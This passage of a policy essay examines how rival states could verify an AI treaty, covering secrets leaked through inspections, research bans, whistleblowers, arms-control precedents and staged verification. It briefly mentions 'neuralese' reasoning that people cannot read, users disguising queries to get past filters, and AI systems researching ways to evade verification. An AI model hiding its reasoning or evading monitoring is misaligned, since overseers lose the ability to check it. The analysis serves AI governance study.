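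A state that fears inspections will expose its secrets will disclose less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty can cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid. Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle because the same tools find both violations and secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes violations easier to detect but also reduces how much access a state can safely allow.

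Daley shows that this could happen, but not that the ceiling would fall faster than detection improves. That depends on what the inspected state hands over. A list of hashes gives a future AI far less to analyse than two years of detailed power readings. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that the same could be done against a hostile state.

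His scheme also depends on what each side expects to gain from a lead. If a small lead would be temporary, both sides benefit from being warned about the other's large training runs. If it might be permanent, the country that is ahead has little reason to let anyone monitor its training.

### Why a leaked algorithm is worse than a leaked floor plan

A stolen floor plan of a data centre helps someone bomb or break into that one building. It is no use to the thief until an attack, and the owner can respond by moving the guards or reinforcing a wall.

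A new training method might fit into ten kilobytes, and an inspector from a rival country who understood the main idea could remember it without taking notes. The rival's engineers could then use it on every chip they had, and the owner could never take it back. If the method tripled efficiency, a country with a million H100s would gain as much as it would from buying two million more, which would cost about $60 billion at 2025 prices. The country would also train better models to help with its research, so it might find the next method sooner.

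Such a leak would also weaken the threshold, because a hidden site that needed 80 H100s to produce a forbidden model in a year would then need only 27. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a related danger in treaties that rely on destroying a violator's data centres. If the violator copies its weights and algorithmic insights beforehand, it starts the race to rebuild with a decisive lead.

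The damage from a leak depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. If a rival would have found the method on its own in six months, the leak saves it six months. Many important methods are already public, but to estimate algorithmic efficiency (A), an inspector most needs to understand the ones that companies still keep secret, and those are probably also the ones most worth stealing.

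### Inspecting without learning too much

Under managed access, the two sides agree in advance what inspectors may see and how. The best precedent is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Coe and Vaynman describe the compromise, which included close monitoring of a single production plant. A sensor at the exit showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged the system good enough.

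Inspectors could count racks and test chips in a data centre while the operator covered the screens and kept the inspectors away from the engineers. That would protect most software secrets, but the inspectors would learn only about the hardware. The equivalent of the missile sensor would be a machine that read the code and reported only whether the code broke the rules.

Cankaya would put that machine in the sealed auditing room and let out only a report in a format fixed beforehand. The format matters because even yes-or-no answers carry information. If a spy had tampered with the machine and the treaty allowed 1,000 such questions a day, the answers could leak a ten-kilobyte training method in 80 days. A limit of ten questions a day would stretch that to almost 22 years, but inspectors would have to choose their questions carefully, and a single follow-up might use up a day's allowance.

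In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that both sides verify an entire data centre, possibly in a neutral location, where they could run such checks on confidential material. Each country's own data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification. The researchers assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that training will work well across many small sites. Even so, they think states could verify rules about data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and improving intelligence agencies' ability to monitor foreign computing without anyone's cooperation.

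Another option is to let a third party see the secrets and trust it to keep them. AI companies have begun to do this with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for somebody else. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

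These evaluators can examine software in ways that treaty inspectors cannot yet. But outsiders have to trust their judgement, because redactions can remove the evidence behind it, as happened with METR's findings at Anthropic. Customers and an American regulator might accept that. China would have little reason to trust an American non-profit, and neither government would want the other's officials to have a staff pass. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspectorate works only if both sides believe that it will report violations and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. Both sides will be hard to convince after the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq.

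Switching off the chips avoids most of the risk to secrets, because inspectors then need to see only seals, disconnected cables and a power meter that stays near zero, none of which reveals a training method. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who doesn't claim to be an expert, expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen. Until then, users would lose access to the models running there.

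## Checking limits on AI research

Closing the large data centres would not stop people from looking for better training methods, because much of that work takes only a few chips. A compute cap might last only two to four years as a result, so the MIRI draft restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. First, steady gains in efficiency would eventually make even home computers dangerous. Second, a sudden jump in efficiency could come with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Third, an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might start to work with far less computing.

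### What the draft restricts

The draft restricts four kinds of research: much better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, better ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Under these rules, it would probably be illegal to develop the method that let volunteers train Covenant-72B over the internet, or to hold the public contest that produced Muon.

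A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. The division could move the boundary as the field changes, but the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could veto its decisions. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting banned research. This is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring an engineer in a second to run experiments on chips in a third.

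### Who would check, and how

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, while each researcher's own government watched for misconduct. The officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies.

Checking limits on AI research is feasible only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two governments could interview 5,000 people every year, but not ten million.

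*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Many apply to organisations that inspectors already know about. An AI system could read a company's code and report only signs of banned research. Researchers could register their plans in advance, and five or more employees from different divisions could sign statements that nobody was breaking the rules. Inspectors could also test new models, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had found a better method or used too much compute. Such an improvement would only be a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict well how capable a model should be.

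Checking declared training runs for unfamiliar methods is more promising, because it would keep a secret group from scaling up its discoveries on the big monitored clusters. The group would have to use its discoveries on hidden chips, which would limit the damage to what those chips can do.

A ban might work fairly well even if it missed some researchers. Scher informally guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would lower the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to about 1.12. The hundredfold margin that lasts four years at the historical rate would then last 42 years. But the remaining researchers would probably try the best ideas first, so progress would fall by less than effort. If progress varied with the square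 root of effort, the margin would last about 13 years.

### Ten people in secret

That average does little to reassure a government that fears one well-run project in a rival state. A state that wants to cheat could give ten researchers eight H100s. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied could have been developed with that much hardware, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

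The usual proposal for detecting banned research is to rely on whistleblowers. The draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. It leaves out rewards, which states might see as paying citizens to betray their country, although Scher's later paper recommends strong incentives. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. A project with 300 people would have a 99.8% chance of exposure within a year, but a team of ten would have an 18% chance, or 45% over three years.

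The state might also block or alter a whistleblower's messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make confidential visits to the verifier, all of equal length, so that nobody can tell who talked. They concede that sending everyone may be impractical at companies like TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which have about 100,000 employees each. The visits also wouldn't help detect a project whose staff aren't on any list.

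Whistleblowers may find it harder to prove violations that involve software. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would let them describe a violation and say where to look, but not carry out code or models except through technology that keeps the material confidential. If an engineer reported a hidden data center, inspectors could look for it, but if the engineer reported a new training method, they might have only the engineer's claim and the government's denial.

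Interviews would produce many false leads. Suppose ten of the 5,000 researchers are working in secret, and a lie detector catches 80% of liars but also flags 10% of honest people. It would flag eight liars and 499 honest researchers. Intelligence agencies could look more closely at those 507 people, and Scher thinks even weak signals could be useful for that. But a cheating state could recruit people who had never worked at a leading company, and interviewers would have no reason to call them in.

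Intelligence agencies could also read messages, watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and run sting operations in which an agent offers a researcher illegal work. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

An agency that found something suspicious could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft requires the host state to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials watch the site and may search anyone leaving. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China sit on it, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse challenge inspections, though no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

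In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the methods for doing so as a "kitchen sink approach". The 2026 paper is more detailed but still calls secret data centres the hardest problem, and names whistleblowers and intelligence work as probably the best ways to find hidden projects.

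A secret team would eventually need more chips to test its idea at scale and use it to train a powerful model, and getting them would make the team easier to find. But if the idea made training ten times as efficient, the team's eight chips could do in a year what 80 could do before.

### Publishing the research instead

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, so that no company or government could build up a lead in secret. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would do their research in data centres on shared campuses, supervised by the US and China. Anyone could read the code, see the results of experiments, or buy computing time to run experiments of their own. Model weights and some of the training data would stay locked inside.

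Information could leave a campus at only about one megabyte a second, and everything that left would go into a public database. At that speed, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight would take more than 11 days.

Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share each one immediately. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese", a way for models to reason in numbers that people can't read. Many researchers think neuralese would be bad for safety, but a company may study it anyway for fear that a competitor will develop it first. If all research were public, the company would see any competitor's serious attempt and would gain no lasting advantage from its own.

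Openness would also let more people look for violations. A company that wanted to hide an illegal training run in its logs would have to fool every outsider who might analyse them, including its competitors. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written for Planned Obsolescence by a member of METR's staff, describes how far current practice is from this. When METR prepared a report on risks at AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. One employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems without being able to discuss the work with a manager. With open research, outsiders wouldn't have to guess which information would matter.

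The drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. The supplement gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements. The last two columns of the table extend those estimates to three years of legal research at the historical rate, which would make training 27 times as efficient. They measure progress on a logarithmic scale and assume that the secret project discovers nothing itself.

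| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks | Hidden project's gain after three years | H100s that could then do the work of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research public | 67% | 9-fold | 9 |
| Researchers come and go, auditors publish redacted reports | 47% | 5-fold | 17 |
| Researchers and auditors can't leave or send information out | 14% | 1.6-fold | 50 |

These figures are too high for Plan A, because it would also slow algorithmic progress directly. According to the supplement, the main protection against leaks is to keep people from developing new algorithmic secrets at all.

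One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this didn't go nearly far enough. The reader argued that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and make leaks a serious crime. Most of the benefit would come from slowing research.

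A member of the project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety arguments, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could run it secretly. The deal would then hold only if each feared the technology enough not to use it, even while suspecting that the other was using it. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad, but still preferred it to publication, which would give everyone the method.

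The disagreement depends on how much computing a dangerous discovery would need. If most valuable methods work only in very large runs, publishing them does little for a project with a few hundred hidden chips. Larsen would like to find ways to encourage that kind of research, since it would help only the legal projects. If a single idea could make 16 chips enough, publishing it would be disastrous for any training threshold. The supplement recommends openness because the AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, but secret projects are the bigger worry for a treaty that depends on a fixed compute limit.

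### A cap on algorithmic progress

In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues proposed a narrower rule for AI companies. It would add a limit on progress in pretraining algorithms to Pachocki's limit on perplexity, to prevent an overhang.

One way to measure improvement in training methods would be to set the compute for a test run at, say, 10²² FLOP and record the loss it reached with methods from the year the agreement was signed. An auditor would then repeat the run with a company's newest methods and check that the loss hadn't fallen by more than the agreed amount. Each test would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s.

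The test would work only for methods that the company handed over. It could also miss methods that work better at larger scale. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An auditor who tested only small runs would see almost no progress. To avoid this, the auditor would have to test at the largest permitted scale. If that were 10²⁴ FLOP, the test would occupy the same 1,000 chips for a month.

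Existing techniques can also become more effective as companies train larger models, so efficiency could rise even if nobody invented new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such techniques as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress won't work without also limiting compute.

Governments could also slow research by restricting the chips available for it. Larsen currently guesses that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Larsen notes that a version of Plan A that relied mainly on compute limits would be easier to enforce. However, no chip limit would constrain a team with eight hidden H100s.

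### Nuclear secrets, radar and lasers

Supporters of a research ban often cite nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials stop inventors from publishing or using inventions that might endanger national security. The reader who wanted clearances for AI researchers also pointed out that Washington has restricted publication about military radar since the Second World War.

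These examples show that a government can restrict technical publication for decades. They are weaker evidence on whether two rival governments could verify that neither was doing the research. The United States kept nuclear and radar secrets from its rivals while continuing to develop both technologies. The reader accepted that if Washington simply hid its AI research from Beijing, Beijing would probably invest more in its own. Building a bomb from a stolen design also requires uranium or plutonium, while many companies and universities already have the chips needed to use a better training method.

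Cryptography resembles AI research more closely, because it also consists of mathematics and code. The US government used arms-export rules to restrict it until 1996. The courts never settled how far such restrictions may go. People often cite *Bernstein v. United States* for the principle that code is protected speech, but Scher notes that the decision isn't strongly binding. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on nuclear secrecy.

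Scientists have sometimes limited their own research, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, but did not ban it. Measures like these could discourage respectable laboratories from doing restricted AI research, but they would not deter a government that had decided to continue.

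People on both sides of the debate also argue about laser enrichment. Lasers can separate the kind of uranium used in bombs, and a cheap way of doing this would make nuclear weapons much harder to control. Scientists still appear free to study new lasers and publish the results, and the authorities would probably step in only when someone started to develop an enrichment system. Some people conclude that governments could likewise leave most computer science alone and step in only when someone tried to publish something like a method that halved the cost of training. But the authorities would have much less time to notice a new AI method, because a researcher can run it the day it is finished, whereas a laser physicist would need years of engineering to build a working enrichment plant.

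### Costs to science and safety

Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state that monitors researchers' computers, approves their papers and interviews their friends will learn far more than whether they are training AI. Even an honest agency could stop harmless work, because it is hard to predict where research will lead. Some researchers would also lose their careers. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a model for helping them.

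Limits on AI research would also hinder safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and some methods improve both safety and capability. *AI 2040 transparency plan* discusses whether regulators should allow a new design that learns from less data and is also easier to interpret. Such a design would help people check what a model is doing, but it would also let a hidden project train with fewer resources.

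The MIRI draft classifies research by what it would make possible, so a researcher's good intentions wouldn't exempt a method that greatly increased capabilities. Regulators could put such work in the controlled class and let it continue under supervision, but the two governments would then have to agree on which projects belonged in that class. Dean and Larsen can tolerate some mistakes in sorting a company's compute because they are measuring shares of a total, but under a research ban, one mistake could release a method that made the threshold obsolete.

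### When AI systems do the research

The draft's plan to track a few thousand people assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI systems in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up. If they are right, a list of the world's best AI researchers may soon be of little use.

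According to Scher, monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. A declared company could have software scan everything its models read and write for signs of banned research. Many companies already scan for other forbidden uses, so Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. But it would be hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covered every chip, and users could disguise their questions, as they already do to get past other filters.

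Automation might make large research programmes easier to find. Human researchers can work anywhere with laptops, but automated researchers need chips to think as well as to run experiments. This is an inference, but rough arithmetic supports it. On the Google figures used earlier, one H100-equivalent processes about 60 tokens a second. If each automated researcher uses 50 tokens a second, 20,000 of them would need nearly 17,000 H100s, which draw about 23 megawatts with their cooling. The methods for finding large data centres could detect an operation of that size.

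Small programmes are more worrying by the same arithmetic. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring, could run about 20 AI researchers day and night. A trillion-parameter model would only just fit in their memory, and the researchers' experiments would need more chips. But a model that did only research might run far more efficiently than Google's average service.

States could try to keep capable models away from such groups. Scher suggests letting chips run only approved models, or allowing new models only if computer code makes up no more than 5% of their training data and they score below a limit on tests of AI research. But testers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and unmonitored chips can run any model whose weights someone has published or stolen.

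Whistleblowers would also become less useful. Scher notes that most AI research currently takes both experts and computing, but that once AI systems are good enough, computing alone will be enough. A secret project that would have needed 300 people might then need only a few to keep the machines running. At the 2% rate used above, the chance that someone reports the project within a year would fall from 99.8% with 300 staff to about 10% with five.

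## Agreeing first and verifying in stages

States can agree on a limit before they finish the verification tools. Three arms treaties from the 1970s set limits that the parties could check only partly, or not at all. The results ranged from a limit that both sides apparently respected for 14 years to one that the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale.

### Three limits that came before full verification

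In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, the part of the SALT I accords that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher is a silo or a tube in a submarine. Satellites could photograph both while they were under construction, so neither country had to send inspectors. In Article V each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

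The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had already begun to fit missiles with several. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. It still had about 1,700 missiles, but they carried roughly 7,000 warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same with bigger missiles. Inspectors could not count the warheads on a missile until START I came into force in 1994.

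In this comparison, launchers correspond to chips and warheads per missile to algorithmic efficiency. The freeze still had some value because it capped one part of the arms race while negotiators worked on the rest. But a missile can lift only so much, so capping launchers also limited warheads, and no such limit is known for algorithms. The fourfold increase took the United States most of a decade. Algorithmic efficiency would increase fourfold in about 15 months at its historical rate of tripling each year. Each side could also watch the other's missile tests on radar, while a company can test a new training method without anyone outside noticing.

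The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to a training threshold, because it banned underground weapons tests above a number, 150 kilotons. Foreign seismographs pick up any explosion that big, so the difficulty lay in measuring it. Seismologists estimate the yield from the magnitude of the tremor, and the formula depends on the local rock. A test at the main Soviet site registered about 0.35 of a magnitude unit higher than one of the same size in Nevada. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of

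10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of more than 400. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with it.

The two sides could have settled this far sooner. In 1974 they had agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only when they exchanged ratifications. By the 1980s the United States was refusing to ratify until verification improved. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a buried cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for any test planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

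Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid that deadlock by calibrating their measurements before anyone ratifies, for example by running known workloads on each other's chips. The long period of apparent compliance with the test limit is less reassuring for AI, because a state gained little from a test of 200 kilotons instead of 150 and couldn't have hidden one of 400. A training run produces no seismic signal, and a government may think that a single run could decide its rivalry with another state.

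The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Article I permits germs in types and quantities that have a protective or peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on what its work is for. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

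In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. So the violation went on for about 17 years before the government admitted it, despite the fatal accident.

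The United States could sign such a weak treaty because it had already given up germ weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons added little, so it expected to lose little if Moscow cheated. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive can't accept that risk so easily. AI is easier to control than germs in one respect, because a large training run needs scarce equipment and a germ laboratory doesn't. But a treaty that counted chips and banned algorithm research without verifying the ban would share the Biological Weapons Convention's weakness.

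### From a shutdown to supervised training

The order of the stages depends on what each verification method requires. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods into those a state can use alone, those that need inspectors to have access, and those that need agreed changes to hardware. States could begin with satellites and intelligence gathering, add inspectors as soon as a deal allowed them in, and add the hardware once someone had built it. Planned Obsolescence likewise describes Plan A as a crude, hastily built stopgap that grows into a mature system.

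| Stage | What stays legal on large clusters | What verifiers must check | Main tools | When proponents expect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | The chips are off, and there are no big hidden sites | Satellites, inspectors, seals, power meters | They exist |
| Inference only | Running approved models | The chips run nothing else and no updates leave | Network limits, memory wipes, taps with replay, proofs | One to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten |
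| Supervised training | Training under an agreed limit | What each run did, and how good the model is | Replay of training records, shared data centres, perhaps zero-knowledge proofs | About five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

A treaty signed today would probably mean a shutdown, as David (in Somerville) expects. Satellites alone can't enforce it. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts with its cooling, and an infrared image would show whether the site was running. But 1,000 H100s draw only 1.4 megawatts, which the power used by pumps, lights and offices could hide, and they can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the racks, disconnect the cables and leave a meter behind.

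A shutdown should be temporary because it is expensive. At 2025 prices, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year would cost about $625 billion. If a chip lasts five years, leaving them all idle for a year wastes $125 billion of hardware, and everyone who relies on the models loses access to them. Governments facing such losses would probably want to reopen the data centres before the tools were good enough.

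AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a way to avoid most of the shutdown. Inspectors would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their work, examine the equipment and receive digital records. An unapproved run would be as hard to hide from them as a takeoff is from an airport's air-traffic control. This is plausible for a big run at a company that its own government inspects, but less so for a run that uses 1% of a large site's chips, or when rivals that fear each other's spies inspect each other.

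The inference-only stage doesn't need perfect tools. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power hidden. If the tools made training on the declared chips 1,000 times slower, those chips could do only as much training as 0.1% of the world's computing power, which matches the low estimate. At the high estimate, a slowdown of about 70 times is enough. Beyond that point, the hidden chips are the bigger danger, and better tools would add little. A network limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack might slow training only tenfold, so it would have to be combined with memory wipes or replay.

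Engineers have built parts of such a system. Amodo Design is working on a pilot of recomputation, and Anthropic says its proofs of inference could help verify compliance with a slowdown. But in Amodo's own progress report on the 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's approach needs, only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, quotes the report.

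Cost isn't the main obstacle to installing network taps. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and that taps on the much faster links inside would cost 0.2–1.5%. For a $5 billion site, that is less than $500,000 outside and $10–75 million inside. The inside taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic instead of all of it, and operators would have to phase them in.

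*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests using the crudest measures to gain time. These might take a year to install and then work for another year before developers found ways to train around them, which would give engineers two years to build something better. Engineers would have less time if AI systems did the research on evasion.

Training could restart when verifiers can check the record of a whole run. Peigné and colleagues don't expect even a proof of concept for cryptographic proofs until mid-2029, and replay can miss a single false interval. The parties also have to agree on what to permit. In Plan A, they set a capability ceiling and raise it at the same time in both countries. They train stronger models from the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when the models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend about ten years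 using them to work on safety.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan is only half a deal, because it explains at length how each government would see the other's computing and could destroy it, but barely says how they would make decisions. Planned Obsolescence quotes the project's answer, which is that the two sides will look at all the research, discuss whatever worries them and perhaps agree to ban it. This relies heavily on goodwill. If either side can veto a change, disagreement leaves an existing ceiling in place, which is safe, but it also leaves a new method legal until both agree to ban it.

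### Three plans compared

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, the scheme by Baker and colleagues, and Plan A all aim for rules on AI computing that rival states could check, but they protect different things and make different assumptions.

| | Plan A | Oxford report | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What verification relies on | Nearly all chips in inspected sites, and open research | Simple verification devices, and a data centre that both sides have checked | Several independent methods that back each other up |
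| What a rival sees | Nearly all AI research | As little as possible beyond the verdict | As little as possible beyond the verdict |
| Projects it is meant to cover | Everything except a small hidden share | Small data centres as well as big ones | Thousands of chips running for months |
| When it could work | One to two years for inference | About five years | Staff-based methods soon, the rest after more research |

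The gap between one year and five comes mostly from the difficulty of the task. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case, in which militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty has to govern even that work in detail. Plan A's early stage requires only evidence that the chips run approved models, and its open research removes many of the secrets. Harack and colleagues also think that states can't yet verify a shared system for detecting emergencies but may be able to after five years of work.

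The UN Scientific Advisory Board sounds more hopeful. It lists the amount of computing, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things that could be verified now or soon. It doesn't say how soon, and it doesn't assume that a hostile military is running the data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, describes approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that they vary in maturity and need more testing.

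Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to avoid depending on any single tool: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, at least one of the six would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶).

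For now, only the three layers that depend on people are close to ready, and the researchers expect states to be able to get around the others until engineers make substantial progress. If each of the three independently caught 40% of violations, together they would catch 78%. They would probably do worse, because one precaution can defeat several layers at once. For example, a state that staffs a secret project with a few loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

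### Starting with inference alone

The AI Futures Project proposes to verify inference first and training later, and much recent engineering follows that order. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against devoting all or most technical and political effort to the first stage. Lui does not dismiss this work or urge engineers to rush into verifying training, which is harder. The choice matters because tools that can verify only inference support a complete halt to training on the monitored chips, while tools that check training would let some of it continue.

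The warning has good grounds. A tool that certifies inference can't distinguish a training run that the MIRI draft permits from one it forbids, so a government with only this tool has to ban both or trust the developer. Governments may never agree to ban both. If they choose a slowdown instead, such as Amodei's waiting period, the most developed tools won't be suited to verifying it.

Companies may also come to count more of what is now training, such as generating practice answers in reinforcement learning, as inference (running a model). An agreement that permitted inference without defining it narrowly would then permit more of this training work every year.

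The reasons for starting with inference are mainly practical. Inference is easier to check by sampling than training is, and the taps, sealed rooms and replay machines would still be useful later for checking training records. If the only alternative is a shutdown, even imperfect checks on inference would let users have their services back.

The two positions are compatible if governments install inference checks in data centres first but fund research on training checks from the start. If training checks need three to five years of research, starting it only after the inference tools are finished would lengthen the halt by that much, and a longer halt gives the parties more reason to abandon it. The audited compute reports that Lifland considers necessary for almost any slowdown don't have to wait for new hardware.

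### After a violation

Proof of a violation will often be missing, so a treaty should say what happens when a state refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI treaty could make refusal a violation in itself. Such a rule avoids years of argument like the one over Soviet test yields. But it works only if the accused state can't block the decision, as one could in the Security Council over germ weapons. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, since its Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus.

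The mildest responses are also the slowest. Other states could stop selling chips to the violator, but that would limit only its next cluster and leave the current one running. It would also hurt China less each year as its own chip factories improved. Trade sanctions might take months to hurt, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the slower rate performs about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's ban level, in three days. There is time for diplomacy only if the limit has been set far enough below the dangerous level. Otherwise, sanctions would punish the violation without stopping it.

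Plan A relies on a much faster threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States in the same way. Either government could switch off and destroy the other's data centres if it detected a breach.

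The threat has to be this severe because Plan A lets computing grow while holding back software. Total computing would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks (365 ÷ 25). In 2040 it would take less than a day (365 ÷ 625).

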